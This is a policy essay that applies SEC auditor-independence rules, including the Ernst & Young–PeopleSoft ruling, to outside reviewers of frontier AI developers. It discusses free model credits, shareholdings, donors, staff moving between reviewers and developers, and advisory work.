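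Assigning reviewers also has drawbacks. Random assignment works for pollution auditors because many of them can take the same measurements, but very few teams can study deception in a frontier model, and each has its own specialty. A developer would probably also tell a reviewer it didn't want no more than the law required, and much of what METR learns at Anthropic depends on staff who talk to it willingly. A government, too, may prefer a reviewer who doesn't cause delays if it wants its own companies to win a technological race or buys their models for its armed forces. The public body would therefore need some protection from ministers, such as fixed terms for its leaders and a duty to publish its choice of reviewers.

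## Using the audited developer's models and compute

A reviewer may still get its tools from the developer even if someone else pays it. Reviewers run many tests, write software and read very long transcripts, and they do much of this with AI models that often come from the company under review. METR, which takes no money from developers, discloses that it uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. (Tokens are fragments of text, and developers measure and bill for the use of a model by counting them.) Accounting firms also need things their clients sell, such as phone lines, software and flights, and an SEC rule governs when they may buy them.

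### Buying from a client

Under Rule 2-01(c)(3), an accountant is not independent if the firm, or certain people in it, has a direct business relationship with an audit client, such as a joint venture. An indirect relationship, which runs through a third party, also rules out independence if it is material, meaning large enough to matter. For example, the auditor and the client might both sell services to the same customer.

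A direct business relationship with a client impairs an auditor's independence, however small the relationship is. In 2000 the American accountants' professional body asked the SEC to exempt immaterial relationships, and the SEC refused. Its reasoning goes back to a 1989 letter to Arthur Andersen, which SEC staff still quote in their guidance. According to the letter, when an auditor and a client go into business together, the auditor's interest is to some degree "wedded to that of its client", even if the audit was objective. The staff's examples of relationships that may impair independence include joint ventures, limited partnerships, investments in a client's suppliers or customers, some leases, and sales by the accountant of anything other than professional services.

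The current rule, in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, also covers business with the client's decision-makers and with shareholders who have significant influence over the client. Before the SEC's latest amendments, the rule referred to "substantial stockholders", according to the Center for Audit Quality's summary, CAQ (2021). The change could matter for AI because large cloud companies own stakes in some developers. If a cloud company had significant influence over a developer, a reviewer's joint product with that company would count as a tie to the developer.

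The rule exempts an accountant who is "a consumer in the ordinary course of business". A witness in the SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2004) explained that without this exception, the auditor of the A&P grocery chain could not have bought a loaf of bread there. The SEC proposed a definition of the phrase in 2000 but dropped it after commenters worried about unintended consequences. Its explanation of the proposal is still a useful guide. An auditor is generally a consumer when it buys routine goods or services on the same terms as other customers, but not when it resells them. A purchase is not routine if it is significant to the firm or its employees.

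A purchase from an audit client can also harm independence if it is significant to the seller. In an older example from the SEC's guidance, an accounting firm sent its customers' tax data to an audit client that ran a computer service. The SEC accepted this, but said independence would suffer if the bills were significant to the accounting firm, to the local office doing the audit, or to the computer company.

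### Ernst & Young and PeopleSoft

The 2004 ruling is unusually relevant to AI because it tested the exception on business software. PeopleSoft sold programs for payroll, personnel and accounts. Ernst & Young earned almost $1.7 million for auditing PeopleSoft's financial statements for 1994 to 1999. Over roughly the same period, its consultants earned about $425 million from installing PeopleSoft's software at other companies.

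The two also shared a product. Ernst & Young's tax group had a program for handling the taxes of employees posted abroad. In 1994 it licensed PeopleSoft's programming tools to build a version that would run inside PeopleSoft's personnel system. Ernst & Young agreed to pay PeopleSoft 15 per cent of each licence fee and 30 per cent of each renewal fee, with a minimum of $300,000. PeopleSoft provided technical help for a further fee and had a say over the product's price, quality and marketing. Ernst & Young licensed only three copies and earned $767,500 from them.

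Ernst & Young argued that it was only a consumer of software tools and that royalties were standard in the industry. Brenda Murray, the SEC's chief administrative law judge, rejected both arguments. Ernst & Young had not consumed the tools, because it passed them on to its own customers inside a new program. PeopleSoft had granted only about six such licences in roughly ten years, and Ernst & Young's senior independence expert knew of no other royalty that the firm had paid to an audit client. Industry practice was also no defence, because the other software companies did not audit PeopleSoft. Because the royalties rose with sales, both companies gained if the product did well.

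Murray treated the consulting work differently. Ernst & Young needed a licence and some contact with PeopleSoft to install PeopleSoft's software, and Murray accepted that it acted as a consumer in the ordinary course of business when it obtained these. But the two companies went much further. Their sales teams met to pick target customers, exchanged confidential client lists and helped each other close deals. Papers from an Ernst & Young planning meeting described the companies as "joined at the hip". An Ernst & Young manager once drafted a letter in which PeopleSoft endorsed Ernst & Young to a customer. A PeopleSoft vice president sent it, and the customer paid Ernst & Young $11.6 million for the installation.

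Murray decided that no reasonable investor would consider Ernst & Young independent after learning that it earned about $500,000 a year from auditing PeopleSoft and $150 million from installing PeopleSoft's products. Nobody had to show that PeopleSoft's accounts were wrong. Ernst & Young also used PeopleSoft's software for its own payroll and accounts, which the SEC's enforcement staff did not challenge.

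The firm's internal checks were weak. Its senior independence expert, a former chief accountant of the SEC, approved the licence after two or three phone calls with the partner who wanted it, without ever reading the contract. The partner in charge of the audit didn't learn of the royalties until April 1999. Staff had an informal list of guidelines against joint marketing, joint sales calls and certain discounts that PeopleSoft didn't offer broadly to the other big accounting firms, but Ernst & Young never formally adopted the list and did much of what it prohibited.

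Murray ordered Ernst & Young to give up its audit fees of $1,686,500 with interest, hire an outside consultant to help it fix its independence procedures, and take on no new SEC audit clients for six months. According to the SEC's *Order Granting Motion for Expedited Entry of Final Order* (2004), Ernst & Young and the enforcement staff jointly asked the Commission to make the decision final quickly, and the Commission did so within ten days. The forfeited fees were about 0.4 per cent of the consulting revenue, so the ban on new clients was probably the heavier penalty.

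An auditor can break the rule with a much smaller project. In a later case, the SEC found that Ernst & Young had lost its independence by making a series of audio CDs with a board member of three of its audit clients. The collaboration ran from October 2002 to May 2004, throughout the PeopleSoft hearings and past the decision.

### Five ways to get a model

Rule 2-01 does not apply to AI reviewers, but its distinctions carry over fairly well to how they obtain models. Paying list price for a publicly available model is the easiest arrangement to defend, because the reviewer buys the same product on the same terms as everyone else, much as Ernst & Young used PeopleSoft's payroll software. A large purchase could still be a problem. If a small reviewer spent a third of its budget on one developer's models and could not work without them, the purchase would be significant to it, and the SEC would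 probably not call it routine. Ernst & Young, by contrast, had billions of dollars in revenue and could have switched to other payroll software.

With a negotiated discount, I would want to know who else can get it.

Software companies routinely give volume discounts, and a reviewer that pays the same price as any other buyer of that volume is still an ordinary customer. A discount that only the reviewer gets is a favour, and it is worse if the developer can renegotiate it while a critical report is in draft. A published discount for all qualified reviewers would avoid most of this problem, because a developer could not use it to reward a particular reviewer.

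Free credits for the evaluation itself don't fit the consumer exception, because the reviewer isn't buying anything. If the reviewer can use them only to test the developer's own model, they look more like the access that any audit requires. A company under audit opens its books, gives the auditors a room and makes its staff available, and nobody counts this as income for the auditor. The main danger is that the developer can narrow the review by granting too few credits, so the two sides should agree on the amount before testing starts, with room for more if early results raise new questions.

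Free credits for a reviewer's other research and engineering are much closer to a gift, because they save the reviewer money. Rule 2-01 has no separate paragraph on gifts. SEC staff judge them under the general standard of independence, considering all the circumstances, including what the gifts are and how often the client gives them. An audit firm that let a client cover a large part of its computing bill every year would struggle to pass that test.

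METR is in roughly this position, since its free tokens support research and engineering as well as evaluations. An older METR statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, mentioned only compute credits "to support evaluation research". METR deserves credit for disclosing the wider use. The boundary between research and evaluation is blurry, because a test that METR develops as research one month may become part of a review the next. A workable rule is to count the credits as support for the reviewer's budget if the reviewer would have to pay for the same work without them.

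Reselling a developer's model clearly falls outside the exception, but building a product on the model is harder to classify. Ernst & Young pointed out that auditors bill their customers for phone calls and deliveries bought from audit clients, and that the SEC had never objected. A reviewer could make the same argument about a monitoring tool that calls a developer's model at list price. But a phone call is incidental to an audit, while the model may provide most of what the tool does, and customers would in effect be buying access to it. Such a product would probably fall outside the exception under Murray's reasoning, and almost certainly would if the developer shared the revenue or helped to sell it. The reviewer would be safer with a tool that works with many models and leaves customers to buy their own access.

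### What free credits are worth

A limit on how much a reviewer may depend on a developer requires a dollar value for credits, and the valuation method can decide whether the reviewer complies. Suppose a reviewer has $8 million in cash and $4 million of credits at list price, and $3 million of the credits come from the developer it is reviewing. That developer supplies 25 per cent of the reviewer's resources ($3 million of $12 million), which breaches a 15 per cent limit. If running the models costs developers only a fifth of list price and the reviewer values the credits at cost, the developer supplies about 7 per cent ($0.6 million of $8.8 million), which is well within the limit.

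If credits are worth a fraction *f* of list price, the developer's share is 3*f* / (8 + 4*f*), which reaches 15 per cent when *f* is one half. Leaving out the credits the reviewer spends on testing the developer's own models also changes the share. The right-hand column below assumes these account for $2 million of the $3 million.

| Value of credits | Developer's share, all credits | Developer's share, without credits for testing its own models |
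|---|---|---|
| List price | 25% | 10% |
| Half of list price | 15% | 5.6% |
| A fifth of list price | 6.8% | 2.4% |

List price is easy to check, but it tends to overstate the value of credits, because large customers often pay less and people use more of something when it is free. The developer under review also sets the price. If it halved its prices while other developers kept theirs, its share in the example would fall from 25 to about 14 per cent, even though the reviewer would receive as many tokens as before.

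The best measure of a reviewer's dependence is probably what it would have to spend to do the same work without the credits. For routine programming, this could be far below the credits' list price, since a cheaper model might do. The cost to the developer is a worse measure, because it reflects the developer's generosity much more than the reviewer's need. Estimating replacement cost involves guesswork, though, so a reviewer should also publish the number of tokens it receives from each developer, their list price and what it used them for. METR calls its free tokens significant on its website but doesn't give a figure beside that statement.

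A theft from METR gives some idea of how much free model access can be worth. In March 2026 somebody stole a key to METR's account for public models from a researcher's badly secured application. Over three weeks the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free (METR 2026). At that rate, a year's use would come to more than $10 million. METR didn't notice at first, partly because its own evaluations use so many tokens and produce so many error messages. Because METR wasn't paying, it also had no budget to limit spending and no monthly bill to give its staff a reason to check. At the time, there was no way to set a limit on such a key.

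### Dependence without a price

Some of the most valuable things a developer can give a reviewer have no list price, because ordinary customers can't buy them. METR, for example, has access to unreleased models, to models without their usual safeguards, and to the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer. A reviewer that gets a new model three weeks before release can also do much better work than one that gets it three days before, even if both use the same number of tokens.

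Developers also set rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send in a given time. A low limit can stretch a week of testing into a month without the developer denying access. METR says its staff have grown used to the many strange errors that occur in large evaluations of unreleased models, including rate-limit errors that don't reflect heavy use. Nothing suggests that a developer has slowed a review on purpose, but a reviewer might struggle to tell if one did.

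Terms of use can also put pressure on reviewers. Developers' standard terms commonly prohibit trying to get around a model's safeguards, which some reviewers need to do. Those reviewers work under an exemption that the developer can narrow or let lapse. If a reviewer drafts its findings with the developer's model, the developer may also be able to read the drafts unless it has agreed not to keep them.

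A developer's strongest influence over a reviewer may come from its power to withdraw a tool. Suppose a reviewer has spent a year building software that uses one developer's model to sort transcripts. If it loses access to the model, it has to adapt the software to another one and measure the error rate again. It may also be unable to reproduce its old results. In DeAngelo's terms, this switching cost raises *V*, the value of staying on good terms with the developer, even if the models' judgements are unbiased and the reviewer pays full price for every token.

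METR's account of the theft also shows how free credits give developers influence over other matters. Before publishing the post, METR sent it to several AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes in response. This was reasonable, since the stolen credits came from one of those companies and the post described how METR protects their secrets. Still, a reviewer that paid for model access like any other customer would have had less reason to consult developers about a post on its own security.

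### Accounting firms that sell AI

The large accounting firms have money, trained staff and long experience with independence rules, so they are obvious candidates to review AI developers, but several of them also do business with those developers. In May 2024 PwC announced that it would be OpenAI's first reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of its chatbot, and its largest customer for the product. In October 2025 Deloitte and Anthropic announced that Deloitte would give more than 470,000 of its people access to Anthropic's model Claude, train and certify 15,000 of them, and work with Anthropic on products for regulated industries. Neither announcement included the financial terms, and the arrangements may have changed since.

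These alliances don't break Rule 2-01 unless the firm also audits the developer's accounts. The accounting profession's own standards also require independence for other formal assurance work, so a firm could not avoid the requirement just by calling its AI review something other than an audit. If the business-relationship rule applied to AI reviewers, PwC could not review OpenAI while reselling its products. PwC could more easily defend its staff's own use of ChatGPT, as long as it paid what other large customers pay and could manage without it.

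Deloitte's position resembles Ernst & Young's when it consulted for users of PeopleSoft. Helping a bank install Claude under a separate contract might be acceptable. It would not be acceptable for Deloitte and Anthropic to share sales leads, endorse each other to customers or develop a product together. Much would depend on how their sales teams behave, which outsiders can't see. Most of the damaging evidence against Ernst & Young came from internal e-mails and planning papers that investors had never read.

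A firm would still have a conflict of interest if it reviewed only its partner's rivals. A firm that resells OpenAI's products, for example, stands to gain if a review damages Anthropic, so it would be biased against Anthropic. The SEC's first question covers this case because it includes conflicting interests as well as mutual ones. A firm could instead sell its consulting arm, as Ernst & Young did in May 2000, or give up its alliances. Either would be expensive, and the fees for reviewing a handful of developers might not cover the cost. Fee limits favour large firms over small specialists, but a strict rule on business relationships could exclude many of the large firms.

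### Loosening the tie

The simplest remedy is for reviewers to pay list price for everything except the tests of the developer's own models. In the example above, the reviewer would have to pay $1 million for the audited developer's models, an eighth of its cash. METR, with its recent $71 million in commitments, could presumably pay for much of its ordinary use, but a small university group might have to do less research. Donors may also dislike their money going to the companies under review. Unreleased models have no list price, so this remedy doesn't cover them.

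Developers could instead put credits into a common pool, like the fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose for reviewers' fees. The pool's administrator would have to issue the API keys and hide which reviewer was using them, since the developers would still run the servers. A pool suits general research better than evaluations, because credits for Google's models can't be used to test OpenAI's, and a developer will know who is testing a model that it has shown to only a few people.

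A contract for irrevocable access would address the developer's power to withdraw it. A developer could promise a reviewer a particular version of a model, at a stated rate limit, until a year after the report appears. The theft at METR shows that a developer must be able to shut off a stolen key at once, especially one to a model without safeguards, so the promise can't be absolute. The contract could allow an emergency suspension but require the developer to restore access within days unless an outside arbitrator agrees that the risk remains. It would also have to cover retired models, because a reviewer can't repeat its tests on a version that the developer has withdrawn from all its customers, even if the withdrawal wasn't retaliation.

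A reviewer depends least on the audited developer when it uses open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published. It can download a copy and run it on its own machines, where the model's developer can neither read the reviewer's drafts nor switch the model off. For sorting transcripts or writing routine code, a somewhat weaker model will often be good enough. If the reviewer rents computing power from a cloud company that owns part of a developer, it is still somewhat dependent, but it can move its copy of the model to another cloud company. To evaluate the audited developer's own model, the reviewer would still need guaranteed access to that model.

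## Donors, shareholdings and former employees

A reviewer that pays for its own models can still employ people who own shares in the developer it reviews, or depend on donations from people who do. Accounting rules cover an auditor's investments and job moves between auditor and client in detail, but they hardly mention donors because accounting firms don't have any.

### What an auditor may own

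The SEC's Rule 2-01 bars an accounting firm from having any direct investment in an audit client, such as stocks, bonds or options. The ban also applies to "covered persons" in the firm and to their spouses and dependants. Covered persons include the audit team and its chain of command, the other partners in the lead partner's office, and senior staff who have done ten or more hours of other work for the client. A junior accountant in another city who has no part in the audit can usually own the client's shares.

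A covered person may not own even one share of an audit client. This is harsh, but it makes the rule easy to enforce. The firm can compare its employees' brokerage accounts with its list of clients, without having to judge whether $500 of stock would sway someone.

Indirect interests break the rule only if they are material. An auditor can normally invest in a broad index fund that owns shares in the client. But the SEC treats a fund's holding as the auditor's own if the auditor helps to choose the fund's investments, or if the fund is undiversified and has at least 20 per cent of its investments in the client. An auditor who inherits shares in a client must sell them within 30 days of both knowing about them and having the right to sell.

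Brundage and colleagues start from the same principle, that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, but they relax it in a footnote. Only lead auditors would have to give up direct equity in the audited company, and they would also disclose indirect conflicts. Everyone else on the audit could keep their shares if they disclosed them. The rule is looser for them because many people who understand frontier models learned about them at a frontier company that paid them partly in shares, and excluding all of these people might leave too few qualified auditors.

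The exception weakens independence considerably, because the specialist who reads the training records largely decides what the lead auditor learns. Suppose the specialist owns $3 million of the developer's shares and finds behaviour that could delay a release. If the delay would cut the developer's value by 2 per cent, reporting the behaviour would cost the specialist $60,000. Disclosing the shareholding alerts readers to this conflict but does not remove it. It would be safer for a shareholder to explain how the system works and for colleagues without shares to judge the risks.

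A lead auditor could also be a front for a subcontractor who has a conflict of interest and does the actual work. To address this risk, Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

Apollo Research has a stricter policy. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it keeps anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from working on that organisation's evaluation, whether or not they would lead it. At least one small specialist therefore considers a wider ban workable. The published summary doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a spouse's shares would count.

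Organisations that review AI systems may also invest in AI companies. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch AI's *Funders* states that the organisation puts part of its money into semiconductor and AI stocks, which it does not name, so that it will have more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a research institute, but an audit firm may not hold any shares in a client. A direct holding in Google's parent company, for example, would break that rule. Epoch AI could keep most of the hedge and avoid the problem by excluding every company whose models it tests.

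### Shares that are hard to sell

A former employee of a private developer can usually sell her shares only when the company organises a sale or approves a buyer, so she may be unable to sell them even if she wants to. Brundage and colleagues mention this difficulty but leave the detailed rules to later work.

The company's control over share sales also gives it power over the reviewer. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had used its exit papers to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they didn't promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat and said it had never taken anyone's shares. But a reviewer who had left under those terms could have lost all of their shares by criticising the company, a much larger loss than a 2 per cent fall in the share price would cause.

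Under the accounting rule on inheritances, the 30 days begin only when the owner is free to sell. A reviewer who holds shares she can't yet sell could similarly promise to sell them at the first opportunity and stay off reviews of that company until she has. If the company allows the transfer, she could also give the shares irrevocably to a charity, as long as the charity doesn't fund her employer. The problem should shrink if Anthropic lists its shares. Employees can typically sell about six months after a listing, and after that there would be little reason to let a former Anthropic employee keep shares while reviewing the company.

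### Changing sides

Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked on its audit for that firm within the year before the current audit began. The SEC's wider version, as summarised by the Federalist Society, covers the lead and concurring partners, and anyone else who did more than a minimum amount of audit work, if they take any job at the client with direct responsibility for overseeing financial reporting.

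The wait reduces the risk that a former auditor will use knowledge of the audit team's checks to hide things from it, and the risk that an auditor hoping for a job at the client will be lenient. But a year is short. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had come from Andersen in 1991, ten years before the collapse, so section 206 would not have affected him.

An older standard deals more directly with people who hope to be hired. Audit firm staff must promptly report any conversation with a client about a possible job. The firm then removes anyone negotiating for a job from the audit and checks that person's earlier work. The PCAOB is now reconsidering this and other old standards. AI reviewers could adopt the same rule immediately, since it needs no legislation and costs almost nothing.

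Rules on auditors taking jobs with their clients would have plenty of use among reviewers of AI systems. In *FYI*, an undated fundraising appeal, METR said it had to compete directly with AI companies for staff and that their soaring pay made hiring harder. A METR researcher can know that a developer might offer them a job before any conversation about one takes place. Requiring researchers to report such conversations doesn't address the hope of a future offer, and a waiting period helps only partly, because a researcher may be willing to wait a year for a much larger salary.

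Copying section 206 exactly could backfire. When the rule is broken, the audit firm loses the client, and the client has to find a new auditor because the law requires an audit. A developer with no duty to admit METR would suffer much less. If METR had to stop reviewing a developer for a year whenever one of its reviewers took a senior safety job there, the developer could remove METR by hiring a reviewer. It would be better for the developer to promise not to recruit its reviewers until a year after their report. California, where several of the developers are based, voids most agreements that stop people from changing jobs, so the promise might need a statute to make it enforceable.

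Rule 2-01 sets no fixed wait for employees who move from a client to its audit firm, but they may not take part in or influence the audit of any period in which they worked for the client. A similar rule would suit AI quite well. A researcher who helped to train a model would never review that model, but could review one that the company began after she left. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods but don't specify their length. Where a long wait would exclude too many people, they would let a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question.

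Letting reviewers take jobs at AI companies can also have benefits, because they can help outside reviewers or argue for them from inside. Tomek Korbak worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research before both joined OpenAI. Korbak became OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack, Boise State Public Radio reports. Balesni asked colleagues why OpenAI was still haggling with reviewers over access that Altman had already promised, according to a statement quoted by thezvi.

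OpenAI then fired both men and a third safety researcher, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. If any of them reviewed OpenAI now, they would know where to look, but readers might suspect a grudge. The accounting rule would bar them from reviewing the period when they worked there, but it would not address a possible grudge.

### Who funds the reviewers

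METR has tightened its rules on donations. In the earlier appeal, it listed gifts from individual employees of AI companies among its "conflicting incentives". It was open to such gifts if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Including donations made at their direction matters because donors often give through a fund that they advise but don't legally own.

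METR's old limit was generous compared with the International Code's 15 per cent threshold for fees from one client, although METR's limit applied to the employees of all developers together. The new rule could be expensive, since these employees are among the people most likely to value METR's work and most able to pay for it. METR seems able to afford the rule. Its *Updates* says the $71 million in commitments from 2026 will pay for risk assessments, incident investigations and tests of monitoring systems, among other projects.

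METR has published a policy on other conflicts and summarises it on its website. It promises to reduce these conflicts where possible and to disclose any that remain in the relevant report. This is closer to the International Code's case-by-case safeguards than to the SEC's flat ban on shareholdings.

Apollo Research generally asks developers to pay a fair market price for evaluations, but refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. A fee at least buys a defined piece of work, whereas a developer can repeat or withhold a grant as a favour. METR avoids fees as well, but this makes it more dependent on donors.

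METR's rule, as its website states it, applies to a developer's employees and doesn't mention investors. A junior engineer at Anthropic can't give METR $500, while a wealthy shareholder who never worked there apparently can. In May 2021 Anthropic announced its first large funding round, of $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led it, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. All three are also behind philanthropic money that reaches reviewers or organisations doing similar work, as the recipients' own lists of supporters show:

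| Investor in Anthropic, 2021 | Route for donations | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Personal gift | Epoch AI |
| Jaan Tallinn | Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he largely finances | METR, Epoch AI |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, of which he is a main funder | Epoch AI |
| Eric Schmidt | Schmidt Sciences, which he co-founded | METR, Epoch AI |

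Epoch AI lists about $47.8 million in donations from Coefficient Giving since 2022, roughly 96 per cent of the donations for which it gives an amount. Of this, $22.7 million came in October 2026 alone. Epoch AI also earns money from contracts, including work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so Coefficient Giving's share of its total income is lower. That share would still be far above any limit that accountants apply to a client. METR's website names many donors without amounts, so an outsider can't do the same calculation for METR.

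The 2021 announcement does not show how much of Anthropic each man still owns, and nothing in these lists suggests that a donor asked for a softer report. Tallinn signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, so he may care more about AI risk than about his investment. But a large stake could still give a funder a strong financial reason to want a mild review. A funder with a $1 billion stake loses $10 million if a critical review cuts the developer's value by 1 per cent, which is as much as many reviewers receive from any donor. The funder might also be more willing to support criticism of the developer's rivals. Promising the shares to charity removes the personal gain, but the charity's future budget then depends on the developer's success.

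The closest parallel in accounting is a private equity firm that owns stakes in both an audit firm and one of its audit clients. Such arrangements are one reason SEC Chief Accountant Hohl wants to review the rules. Much depends on whether the investor can influence the audit firm. A donor that provides nearly all of a reviewer's gifts can influence the reviewer, even if it never does. Reviewers could still accept the money, but it would help if donors published their stakes in developers whenever they fund a reviewer and committed the money for several years, so that one unwelcome report doesn't put it at risk.

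### Goodfire, backed by one developer and assessing another

Goodfire, the interpretability company among OpenAI's four embedded reviewers, has taken money from Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Anthropic joined Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025 (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). This was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company, according to *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Goodfire had earlier received money from a fund that Menlo and Anthropic lead together.

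Anthropic directly invested $1 million in Goodfire, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. That was 2 per cent of the round. If the round valued Goodfire at $250 million (an assumption for illustration), Anthropic bought 0.4 per cent of the company. At the $1.25 billion valuation in Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced its next round, this stake would be worth at most $5 million, a very small sum for a company of Anthropic's size.

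Menlo is probably the more important link. It is a large investor in Anthropic, and it also led Goodfire's 2025 round, after which one of its partners joined Goodfire's board. A director can influence which customers a company takes and what it publishes, which a 0.4 per cent shareholder usually can't.

Accounting rules would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic. Under Rule 2-01, an auditor is not independent if the client owns, or has agreed to buy, any direct investment in the audit firm. No specific provision covers a stake owned by the client's rival. The rules are meant to protect investors from an auditor who is too friendly to its client, and a rival's money would more likely make the auditor hostile. This situation is also rare in accounting. State laws generally require licensed accountants to own most of an American audit firm, and the same large firms routinely audit competing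 companies.

That leaves the general standard, which SEC staff apply even when no specific prohibition covers the case. The test is whether a reasonable outsider would doubt Goodfire's findings about OpenAI because Anthropic once invested $1 million in Goodfire. The outsider probably wouldn't if Goodfire disclosed the stake in its reports. Leaks might be a greater worry, since Goodfire's researchers will see internal signals from OpenAI's training runs. But a leak would mainly hurt OpenAI, which chose Goodfire knowing who its investors were.

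OpenAI is a stronger source of pressure. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was investigating its security breaches, its leaders spoke with Goodfire several times and explored buying the company for more than $5 billion, The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. The price would have been more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. ITHome says Goodfire's management thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

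Turning down such an offer suggests some independence of mind, but Goodfire's shareholders now know that the company Goodfire is assessing might pay billions for it, and their other plan depends on selling to developers. Talks that ended without an agreement don't break the SEC's rule. The standard on job negotiations is a better model. It requires an auditor who is discussing a job with a client to leave the audit. Similarly, a reviewer discussing its own sale to the developer should stop the review, and should probably wait some time after the talks fail before starting one.

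Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. If so, OpenAI can hire whomever it likes but should not present the result to the public as an independent assessment.

### Shared beliefs

Some officials in the Trump administration distrust the reviewers because of their ties to effective altruism, a reason that has little to do with money. The movement tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good, and many of its members see advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that these ties had threatened to make outside review unacceptable to Trump. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". Trump nevertheless endorsed outside auditors in the accord he signed with AI companies in September 2026.

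Accounting rules on auditor independence cover shares, jobs and fees, not beliefs. Shares, jobs and fees leave records that an inspector can check, while beliefs don't, and people can deny or change them. A test of belief would also let officials or clients exclude critics by calling them ideologues. Auditing standards require professional scepticism, so an auditor who expects managers to exaggerate is following them. The SEC's general standard does require an impartial mind, and could in principle apply to an auditor so committed to a conclusion that no evidence would change it, but worrying about AI doesn't show that a reviewer is that committed.

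The complaint is partly reasonable. People who share a movement often share funders, friends and former employers, and may all overlook the same weak argument. Anthropic has had close ties to effective altruism from the beginning, so the bias could make reviewers too kind to Anthropic as easily as too harsh on the industry. The rules on shares, jobs and donors can address much of this without requiring anyone to declare a philosophy.

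The reviewers answer mostly by describing how they work. METR says its highest priority is that its assessments of companies are accurate and impartial, though it openly says it believes humanity could lose control of AI. Epoch AI says that its staff disagree about whether AI progress will be good for the world, that it doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and that it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. Such statements are easy to make, but METR's published findings offer some support for its claim of impartiality. Its *Frontier Risk Report* was partly reassuring about rogue deployments, and a group determined to frighten people would be unlikely to publish that.

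Support for outside review also extends beyond effective altruists. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, is a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, although that doesn't commit him to every claim in the paper.

Sacks's charge of "pseudoscience" is a criticism of method, which reviewers can answer with better methods. Brundage and colleagues suggest that reviewers register their questions, measurements and criteria for success before seeing results, and document the work well enough for another team to repeat it. Registering the criteria first prevents a reviewer who expects disaster from changing the threshold after the model passes. Officials who suspect bias could also choose the team that repeats the work.

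## Advising a developer and then reviewing it

A reviewer that takes no money from a developer and owns none of its shares can still end up judging its own work. Andersen judged its own work at Enron, where it advised on the Raptors and then audited them. Congress responded with section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which lists services that an auditor may not sell to a company it audits. No such list binds AI reviewers, and some of the best known have advised developers whose safety claims they now assess.

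### What an auditor may not sell

Section 201 lists eight kinds of prohibited service and lets the PCAOB add others. Rule 2-01, as given in SEC (2021), lists ten because it splits two of the eight. Each service creates at least one of the four problems the SEC looks for, which are sharing or conflicting with the client's interests, auditing one's own work, acting as management, and advocating for the client.

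| Banned service | Example | Question it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Preparing the accounts or the data behind them | Own work |
| Financial information systems | Designing software that produces figures for the accounts | Own work |
| Appraisals and valuations | Putting a price on a subsidiary | Own work |
| Actuarial services | Calculating a pension liability | Own work |
| Outsourced internal audit | Testing financial controls on the company's behalf | Own work, management |
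| Management functions | Making or supervising the client's decisions | Management |
| Human resources | Finding or recommending a finance chief | Management |
| Broking and investment banking | Promoting the client's shares | Advocacy, shared interest |
| Legal services | Work that only a licensed lawyer may do | Advocacy |
| Expert services unrelated to the audit | Giving an expert opinion for the client in a lawsuit | Advocacy |

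Half the list is about self-review. An auditor who calculated a client's pension liability is unlikely to look hard for mistakes in it a few months later, and if they found one, they would have to admit the error to a paying client.

The rule allows an auditor to provide the first five services in the table only when it is reasonable to conclude that the auditor won't have to check the results. SEC staff presume that the auditor will have to check them, and they don't accept small size as a defence. An auditor may not keep the books of even a tiny subsidiary, because deciding that the subsidiary is too small to examine is part of the audit.

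The staff's guidance also covers help that looks harmless. If an auditor gives a client a template for its financial statements, the staff treat this as taking part in preparing them. An audit firm may license its tax-return software to a client with the audit committee's approval, but not an add-on that calculates the tax figures for the client's accounts, even if the client's own employees enter those figures in the ledger. A firm also can't repair a breach afterwards. If it kept a company's books in one year, it can't re-audit that year, though it may audit the next.

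However, the rule allows an auditor to help a client understand the methods, models and assumptions behind an actuarial figure, provided the client does the calculation.

### Approval and the European cap

An auditor may sell a client other services, including much tax work, if the client's audit committee approves them first. The committee can approve each contract, or it can adopt a detailed policy covering particular services and be told of each one bought under it. It may not leave the decision to management. The SEC allows late approval only if the services make up no more than 5 per cent of what the client pays the auditor that year, the company did not recognise them as non-audit work when it hired the auditor, and the committee approves them before the audit ends.

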